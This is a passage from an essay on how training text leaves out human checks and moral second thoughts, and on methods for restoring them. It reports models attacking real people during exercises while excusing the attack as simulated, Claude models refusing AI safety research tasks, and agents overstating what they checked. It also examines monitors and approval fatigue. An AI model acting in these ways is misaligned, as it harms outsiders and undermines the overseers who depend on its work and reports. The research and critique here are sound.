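The answers and the attacks came from separate runs that started from the same summary, though news reports made it sound as if the model admitted an act was harmful and then committed it. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, for example, says that the model agreed and then proceeded. The comparison shows that Mythos 5 had enough information to recognise the harm if asked, but not that the copy that attacked thought of it, and often it apparently didn't. Across the models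 tested, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

This resembles the engineer's situation more closely than the blackmail study does. Nobody had threatened to replace Mythos 5 or arranged a moral dilemma for it. It was working to finish a job, and the objection was available in the text it was using.

Ordering the model not to attack had much more effect than giving it the facts. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, attacks fell from 25 of 25 runs to 3 of 25. Järviniemi and colleagues are reasonably troubled by those three, since a sample that small is consistent with a true rate of up to about 30%. The other 22 runs suggest that Mythos 5 could stop at this point and usually did when told to, but that it would not stop just because it knew it was about to harm somebody.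 An engineer's moral second thought has to work without such an order, because no one else has noticed that anything is wrong.

Other models showed a similar gap. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 all often continued in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked.

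#### Warnings before and after the attack begins

Anthropic's replays of the incident seem to contradict AISI's result. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Anthropic added a warning to Mythos 5's notes, before the attack began, that its actions could harm real people. With the warning, the model started the attack in 13% of replays, down from 83%. Once the attack was under way, it stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

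Timing probably explains much of the difference. AISI made its edits when the model had chosen a target and was about to submit the code, so its experiment resembles Anthropic's later interventions. The wording differed too, since Anthropic's early warning mentioned harm directly while AISI's clarifications were mostly about who the developer was. If timing is the main reason, these models are better at weighing moral concerns before they choose a plan than at reconsidering the plan afterward.

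Anthropic calls the effect momentum. After several steps, the model's own progress notes led it to treat its approach as already sound. Mythos 5 was in effect reading a finished plan that it had written itself. The original summary described real people with words such as "persona" and "sim", so a guess from earlier in the run had become part of the task description. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced those words with neutral ones in all their experiments, and the attacks continued, so the labels do not fully explain the attacks.

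Some models had second thoughts that did not last. In a few runs, a model reasoned about harm, stopped planning an attack on one target, and later attacked the developer.

#### Moral reasoning as an excuse

Mythos 5 usually justified itself by saying that the developer was part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often models gave each of 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument when asked whether the developer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed to a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers also use such assistants. In 12%, it treated the year being 2026 as a sign that the world was artificial.

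Two of the arguments had a moral premise. One, in 17% of Mythos 5's answers, was that a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the developer could not be one. The other, in 34%, was that an exercise must have a reliable solution, and one answer added that it would be unethical for the designers to depend on a real, uninvolved person. The model was right that nobody should attack a stranger for the sake of an exercise, but it should have treated this as a reason to stop rather than as evidence that the developer was part of the exercise.

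All of the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which allowed the task to continue. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and Anthropic's September assessment of other incidents had described something similar. Lack of ability doesn't seem to be the cause, because Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did. It also became more likely to say that the developer was simulated as it got further into the task, even with all 16 clarifications in place. So its moral judgement went wrong along with its behaviour, drifting towards whatever would permit the next step.

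This resembles Batson's coin flippers, though perhaps only superficially. The evidence is what the models wrote, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't independently verify that these statements reflect what drove the behaviour.

### Whether the newer models have better consciences

AISI also built 100 simulated exercises in which a model had run out of permitted approaches. The table shows how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason they gave in the runs where they didn't.

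| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
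| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong or outside its instructions, while GPT-5.5 mostly found it too difficult. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's attitude could be dangerous, and a test that counts only attacks would not show this difference. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs ended early when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

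GPT-6 Astra's behavior is harder to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. An agent that believes no real people are involved has less reason for moral hesitation, although the attacks were still outside its instructions.

XenoSpectrum describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over why newer Claude models improved. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they suspected a test. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of runs, and the later Claude models did so much more often. Like AISI's tests, Anthropic's replays showed an improvement. Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model started the attack in 0% to 13% of cases, though suspicion of a test could have lowered those numbers too.

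Models do sometimes object without prompting. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that two Claude models often refused to take part in AI safety research tasks, citing concerns about the tasks. Those refusals obstructed work meant to make AI safer, so more moral hesitation is not automatically an improvement. Anthropic's replays also suggest that refusing a task is easier for a model than abandoning one after hours of work.

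### Why missing text is only one explanation

The argument about finished plans fits these results in one respect. Training text contains both moral reflection and plans, but mostly in separate documents. A model that learned from them might discuss ethics well when asked but, as with self-correction, not use that skill when continuing a plan. This is roughly what AISI observed.

Post-training could produce the same pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. They also suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that reached whatever conclusion helped complete the task, true or not. They describe their evidence for this as indirect because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

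None of the studies varied the pretraining text, so their results can't separate these explanations. The effects of the instructions and warnings that researchers added show that a model's behaviour depends on its context, but they don't explain why the model needed the warning. A direct test would train one model on plans that include their writers' moral objections and another on the same plans with those objections removed, then give both models a task in which a harmful approach works.

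Even that test might show a modest effect, because training text contains excuses as well as objections. People have written at length about why the victim didn't count, why the rules didn't apply this time, and why somebody else must already have approved. Mythos 5's claim that no responsible organiser would have put a real person in its way is an excuse of the last kind. If models learn such reasoning from people, more records of how people think about hard choices would teach them both to have second thoughts and to explain them away.

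## Ways of putting the missing steps back

If training text leaves out how people reach their decisions, the most direct remedy is to pay people to write it down. MIRI tried this with the Visible Thoughts Project, announced in late 2021.

### Paying people to write down their thoughts

MIRI's project used text adventures, in which a player types actions and a "dungeon master" invents what happens next. MIRI wanted writers to act as the dungeon master and to write down their thoughts before each passage of story. In its sample, a student at a magical academy hears a shout on the way to breakfast. The dungeon master writes in the notes that a fire mage named Morven has just found a zombie, and that the student's roommate, Lior, recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. The player reads only Lior's remark that he hopes Morven isn't about to set the academy on fire. A model trained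 on the story alone would have to guess why Morven shouted.

MIRI planned to collect ten stories and then about 100 more. Each would have around 1,000 steps, with an average of 250 words of thoughts per step, and would take a skilled author about two months. MIRI would then retrain a model such as GPT-3 to predict the dungeon master's next thought from the story so far, and to write the next passage from the story and that thought. The thoughts had to help produce the passage, so explanations added afterwards didn't count. The main aim was to make models easier to understand. An operator could read the thoughts, change one, and see whether the story changed. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for safety plans that depend on readable thoughts, but wanted evidence on how far existing systems could produce such thoughts.

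MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten accepted stories and set aside another $1 million for anyone who could produce 100 more. In March 2023 it replaced the $20,000 prizes with a rate of $10 per step. It stopped recruiting writers that October and closed the project in May 2024. The one-sentence closing notice gives no reason or results, so the project provides a design but no evidence that it works.

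The planned dataset was probably large enough to teach a model a habit. Its 30 million words are about 40 million tokens, nearly five times the amount of rewritten web text that changed how Llama backtracked in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment.

The content is a bigger problem. MIRI's format explicitly provides for only one of the unrecorded checks, by letting writers add notes when the story had no obvious way forward and the dungeon master had to back up and rethink. A dungeon master has nothing to test, because whatever they write becomes true in the story. Engineers could keep similar notes while planning real migrations, and those notes might include doubts, phone calls and scruples. But writers paid for each accepted step have a reason to submit thoughts that lead neatly to the next passage. They may also leave out worries too vague to put into words, like the one that led to the phone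 call about the backup.

### Having a model reconstruct the thoughts

Ruan and colleagues avoid the cost of human writers by having a language model infer the latent thoughts from the finished text. If X is a piece of text and Z is the thinking behind it, their model learns

p(Z, X) = p(Z) p(X | Z)

Here p(Z) is the probability of the thought, and p(X | Z) is the probability of the text once somebody has had that thought. The same model also learns q(Z | X), which works in the other direction and proposes thoughts that could have led to the text. Training has four steps:

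1. A program splits each document into chunks of about eight sentences.
2. A language model reads each chunk and the text before it, and writes down the thinking that might lie behind the chunk.
3. A random choice puts the thought either before its chunk, which teaches the model to think and then write, or after it, which teaches the model to infer thoughts from text.
4. The model trains on the combined text by ordinary next-token prediction.

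In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the thoughts for 480 million tokens of mathematical web text. Ruan and colleagues then continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on the result. The table shows its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The original text, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
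| 8 billion tokens of original text, without repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The original text with reconstructed thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The thoughts helped more than giving the model about 17 times as much human text. Some of that gain may come from knowledge that GPT-4o-mini added to the thoughts, but GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases, which helped less.

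After a start with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, a model can also write its own. In this version, it proposes four thoughts for each chunk and picks one at random, with chances in proportion to

w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X)

The numerator favours thoughts that are plausible in themselves and make the text easy to predict. The denominator corrects for thoughts that the model generates too readily. The next model trains on the chosen thoughts and then generates thoughts for the following round. Performance improved for at least three rounds.

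#### Whether these are the writer's thoughts

The method can supply a thought the writer never had. Suppose the writer of the migration plan included step two, "restore the backup on a spare machine", because a colleague had just admitted that nobody had tried a restore since the spring. Another possible reason is that restoring a backup first is standard practice. Say the standard-practice thought has a probability of 10% and makes the step 50% likely, while the true thought has a probability of 0.1% and makes the step 90% likely. Multiplying each pair gives 0.05 and 0.0009, so even if the method works perfectly, it ranks the standard-practice reason above the true one by about 56 to 1.

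Guessing that an unknown engineer wrote the step out of habit is sensible, since most people who write it probably do. But the model then learns that the step comes from knowing good practice, when this engineer wrote it after finding out something about this particular backup. The abandoned first draft is even harder to recover. If it left no trace in the final plan, adding it to the thought makes the thought less probable without making the plan easier to predict.

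The instructions to GPT-4o-mini also encourage this. The model is supposed to supply missing background knowledge and step-by-step reasoning, and the published summary of the prompt includes nothing about wrong turns. Ruan and colleagues describe the thoughts as having "a consistent and clean form". In their example, an awkwardly written web page explains a statistical method, and the thought in front of it neatly explains why the method needs one of its steps. The page's author may have understood the step that way, or may have copied it from somewhere and struggled to explain it.

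Tidy justifications evidently help a small model with mathematics. They might also help with moral second thoughts, because a reader can work out from step nine why someone would archive idle accounts instead of deleting them. They could do harm when the missing step is a test or a consultation, because a model that reconstructs the line "I phoned a colleague, who said the backup was untested" has invented a phone call. Training the next model on many such lines would give it more examples of invented checks, and agents already overstate what they have checked. Ruan and colleagues measured only how well the model answered mathematics and science questions and predicted text, so it is unknown how large either effect would be.

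### Recording how people work

Recording the work as it happens avoids having to guess the missing steps. A keystroke log contains the draft that the engineer deleted, and a message archive contains the question to the colleague if the engineer typed it.

#### A model with a delete key

An ordinary language model can't delete a word it has written and can only add a correction after it. *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) presents small models that predict editing actions instead. At each step, the model inserts a token, moves a cursor, deletes the token to the left of the cursor, or stops, and a separate program applies the action to the text. Such a model could learn directly from a log of someone writing.

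Instead of using recorded keystrokes, Diab used a program to invent an order in which someone could have written each text. To teach deletion, the program typed a wrong token from the surrounding text at about one place in twenty, deleted it immediately and typed the right one. Training did not include predicting the wrong tokens, so the models learned to delete mistakes without learning to make them.

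The models then made 68,526 deletions while writing freely, and all but 15 removed the token they had just typed. Diab also planted single mistakes to test which ones the models would delete. The probability of deletion was 85% to 87% for a repeated word but only 5% for a plausible wrong word, about the same as for a correct word (4%). So the models had learned to fix roughly the kind of mistake they had seen corrected, in the same place. The engineer's first draft was the opposite kind of mistake. It was long and plausible, and the engineer saw what was wrong only after finishing it.

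Models with at most 300 million parameters may be a poor guide to what larger ones would learn, and real logs contain more varied corrections. But most of the changes people make in those logs are also minor, as the ScholaWrite recordings of students showed. A model trained on them would become much better at rewording than at abandoning plans, unless developers picked out the rare large revisions.

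Diab trained another version, Reviser-Edit, on pairs of drafts and revised texts, some of them written by people. On one editing test, it beat a model of the same size that rewrote the whole text, and it needed a third as many steps. But it was worse at leaving good text alone, even though its training data included some texts that needed no change. When Diab gave it sentences that people had already revised, it returned only 4% to 5% unchanged, compared with 26% to 30% for the rewriting model. Ordinary revision histories would help little with the problem, because someone who rereads a plan and finds nothing wrong makes no edit.

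#### Keystrokes and old messages

AI companies began collecting records of real work on a large scale in 2026, though not always the parts that show people checking. In April, Meta announced that it would log its employees' keystrokes and mouse movements. According to LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026), Meta wanted examples of people clicking buttons and using dropdown menus. The logs might also have captured deleted sentences and long pauses, but Meta's stated aim was to teach agents to operate a computer.

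More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme (Mathur, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*). Meta suspended the programme in June after the collected data became visible across the company (TechSpot, 2026, *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible*). It was still suspended in September, and Meta had not said whether it had trained any model on the data.

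Old messages are a better source because people ask each other questions in them. Spirit Airlines, an American budget airline, shut down in May 2026, and Google agreed to buy its internal data for $10 million. A judge approved the sale on November 17. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the data include an estimated 100 million emails and half a billion messages from Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program. The price is less than two cents per message, while MIRI offered $10 for a step of about 300 words. CNA's *US bankruptcy judge approves Spirit Airlines data sale to Google* reports that Google plans to use the data for product development and AI training.

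Before the ruling, Google promised to exclude employees' medical, safety and disciplinary records and to remove details that identify people. Employees had good reason to want these protections. But the safety and disciplinary records might have shown staff raising objections. It may also be harder to see why someone asked one colleague and not another without names and roles.

Failed startups are another source. SimpleClosure, which helps them shut down, has handled more than 150 deals through a platform for selling code and workplace data, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One buyer is Surge AI, which prepares training material for AI developers. Nick Heiner, who leads that work, looks for archives that cover everything from disagreements to difficult decisions, according to VirasoroVirtual's *Las startups que cierran venden sus datos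 a laboratorios de IA* (2026). This comes close to asking for the checks that finished plans leave out. The archives should also contain failed plans and some of what people said about them afterwards. But no company has published a test comparing models trained on such records with models trained on other data.

Many buyers use the messages to build simulated workplaces for reinforcement learning, a use Gizmodo also reports, rather than having models imitate them. beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data* describes one called Roots, a mock holding company where agents practise financial services tasks and complex calendar management. A model that imitates old messages can learn how and when people ask for help, while an agent in a simulated office can learn to search the messages for somebody's remark about the backup, but only if finding it improves the score.

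Even a complete archive would lack phone calls, and selling archives may change what people put in them. Employees often don't know their employer could sell their messages, according to Realtid's *AI-bolag vill ha dina jobbmejl*. Once they find out, they may move sensitive conversations elsewhere, including objections such as "I think this is wrong," which are more sensitive than questions such as "has anyone tested this?"

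### What reinforcement learning rewards

Reinforcement learning can teach a model checks that no document demonstrated, because it uses scores and doesn't need examples to copy. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a migration in a simulated company, and nobody has told it to do a dry run. Three attempts include one, and all three succeed. Of the other five, two succeed. One common method compares each attempt's score with the group average. With 1 point for success and 0 for failure, the average is 5/8, or 0.625, so each success counts as +0.375 and each failure as −0.625. The three attempts with a dry run total +1.125 and the other five total −1.125, so training makes dry runs more likely.

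Training can strengthen a check only if the model sometimes tries it. If the model does so in 0.6% of attempts, the rate at which one pretrained model reflected on its mathematics unprompted, about 5% of groups of eight attempts will contain an example, which is plenty over thousands of tasks.

Like asking a colleague a question, a dry run takes time or effort, so it is worth doing only if it prevents enough mistakes. In a training environment where plans rarely fail, or where failures don't affect the score, a dry run barely improves the score, so the model learns to skip it.

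#### Checks on text without a right answer

*R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models check their work much more in mathematics than in writing. Letting Qwen3-8B reason before answering raised its accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 20.9% to 67.3%, but raised its score on WritingBench, a test of open-ended writing, only from 71.2 to 71.8. The models verified answers and backtracked in mathematics, which often helped, but they hardly did either when writing and mostly planned what to cover. A plausible reason is that mathematics has right answers that training can reward. A migration plan on paper is more like an essay, since a scoring program can't look up whether it is right.

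Liu and colleagues then trained the missing habit into the models. One model wrote a draft, and a second model, the judge, criticised it against a list of criteria. The first model reworded the criticisms as if they were its own doubts, with phrases such as "Wait, I found that", and revised the draft. The researchers kept only revisions that raised the judge's score. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 3,000 of these examples, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

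Part of the reward in that last stage was for the doubts. A doubt scored +1 if the judge agreed that the problem was real, that the proposed fix met the criteria, and that the final text carried it out, and −1 otherwise. Fine-tuning raised the model's WritingBench score from 71.8 to 80.7. Reinforcement learning raised it further, to 82.2 when only the final text was scored and to 83.8 when the doubts were scored too. Most of the improvement therefore came from the fine-tuning examples, in which the doubts had started as another model's criticism.

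This scoring suits faults that a judge can find by reading, but it might discourage the engineer's kind of worry. In the earlier example, 95% of backups work, so a doubt about the backup will usually be unfounded, and this reward would probably count it as a false alarm. People take precautions that usually find nothing because the rare failure does so much damage, and a score based on the number of real problems found doesn't account for that damage.

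Reinforcement learning may also improve results without adding any checks. Diab applied it to the models that had a delete key, penalizing repetitive text. The models' writing became less repetitive, but they deleted slightly less often, so they seem to have improved by making fewer mistakes rather than by catching more. That works just as well on familiar tasks, but a model that has learned to avoid familiar mistakes may have no way to catch unfamiliar ones.

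#### Scruples and giving up

Scoring a model on whether it finishes the task doesn't automatically reward moral second thoughts. Suppose the simulated company wants to cut its storage costs, and one of the model's eight attempts keeps the idle customers' invoices and misses the target. That attempt scores below average, so training makes the model less likely to keep the invoices. Reinforcement learning could therefore remove a scruple the model had learned from human text.

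Giving up raises a similar problem, because if only success earns points, an agent gains nothing by stopping, just as a model gains nothing by writing "I don't know" on most tests. A penalty for harmful failure can help too. If success earns 1 point and a harmful failure loses 4, the agent scores better on average by stopping unless it is at least 80% likely to succeed. But somebody has to set the size of the penalty and make sure the score reflects the damage.

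Developers can also reward restraint by including impossible tasks in which stopping is the right answer, having a judge look for harm to outsiders, or simulating a colleague who answers questions. Anthropic reported that adding training environments aimed at alignment reduced the reckless behaviour behind its security incidents. But a developer has to foresee the kind of harm or supply a judge that can recognise it, while the engineer thought of the customers' invoices without either kind of help.

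### Checks outside the model

A company can also check the model's plans from outside without changing the model, whatever caused the model to skip the checks. A person can approve the agent's actions, a second model can review them, or software can carry out the plan in stages.

Some measured benefits are large. Software that held agents to their own plans nearly doubled their success in a simulated household, and separating planning from execution cut attempts at impossible tasks by about two thirds. But the surgical checklist, which seemed very effective in the first eight hospitals, achieved little across Ontario, so an outside check can also become a formality.

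#### Approval by habit

People who get a long series of harmless requests tend to stop reading them. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and about one request every five days is dangerous. If the person approving them comes to read only one in ten carefully, and recognises 90% of the dangerous ones they read, they stop 9% of the dangerous requests. Now suppose a filter passes on only the ten requests it rates riskiest each day, including 80% of the dangerous ones. If the person reads all ten with the same care, they stop 72%. These numbers are invented to illustrate that asking less often can make approval safer if the filter is good at spotting risk.

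In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, experienced users turn approval off more often than new users, which looks like habit, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Many may have moved from approving each action to watching the work as a whole. The data don't show which approach catches more mistakes.

An approver also needs to know what a step would do and whom it would affect. A request that reads "Run step nine?" is easy to approve without much thought, while "Delete the invoices of 40,000 customers without telling them?" gives the approver a chance to reconsider the step on moral grounds, which the agent didn't do.

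#### Review by a second model

A second model doesn't get tired, but it can be as overconfident as the first, as the reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment were. It can also accept the first model's reasoning too readily, as the monitor did with Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation.

Reviewers might do better if they didn't read that reasoning, since separate copies of Mythos 5 judged the same evidence better without the preceding context. But even a reviewer who comes to the migration plan fresh can't tell from it what state the backup is in. To find out, the reviewer needs permission to restore the backup or phone the colleague.

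#### Carrying out a plan in stages

Staged execution can reveal a fault that nobody suspects. Suppose the company has 500,000 customer records, and 5,000 of them hold dates that the new database rejects. If the software first moves 500 records chosen at random, the chance that none of them is faulty is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If it moves 500 of this year's records instead, it will probably find no fault, because the bad dates are in old records. The first batch therefore has to resemble the rest. Staging also limits the damage, since a failure in the first batch affects only 500 records.

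It helps less with steps that the company can't do in part or undo, such as wiping the old machine. It also doesn't catch a wrong plan that runs without errors. For example, deleting the idle accounts would go smoothly in every batch.

The table gives a rough judgement of which checks each method could restore. Most entries are inferences, because researchers have mainly measured these methods on mathematics, editing and task success.

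| Method | Revising or abandoning drafts | Testing | Hesitating and consulting | Moral second thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write down their thoughts | Yes, if they include wrong turns | Only as a description | Doubts, but few real replies | Yes, if they admit to them |
| A model reconstructs the thoughts | Partly, since lost drafts leave few clues | No, it would invent the tests | No, it would invent the conversations | Partly, where the text hints at the reason |
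| Recorded work | Yes, but mostly small edits | Yes, if the logs include results | Yes for messages, no for phone calls | Seldom, because people avoid writing them down |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, where it raises the score, but seldom giving up | Yes, if skipping the test lowers the score | Only if asking can raise the score | Only if the score includes the harm |
| Checks outside the model | Partly, since a reviewer can reject a plan | Yes, through staged execution | Yes, if the reviewer knows more than the model | Yes, if a person sees who is affected |
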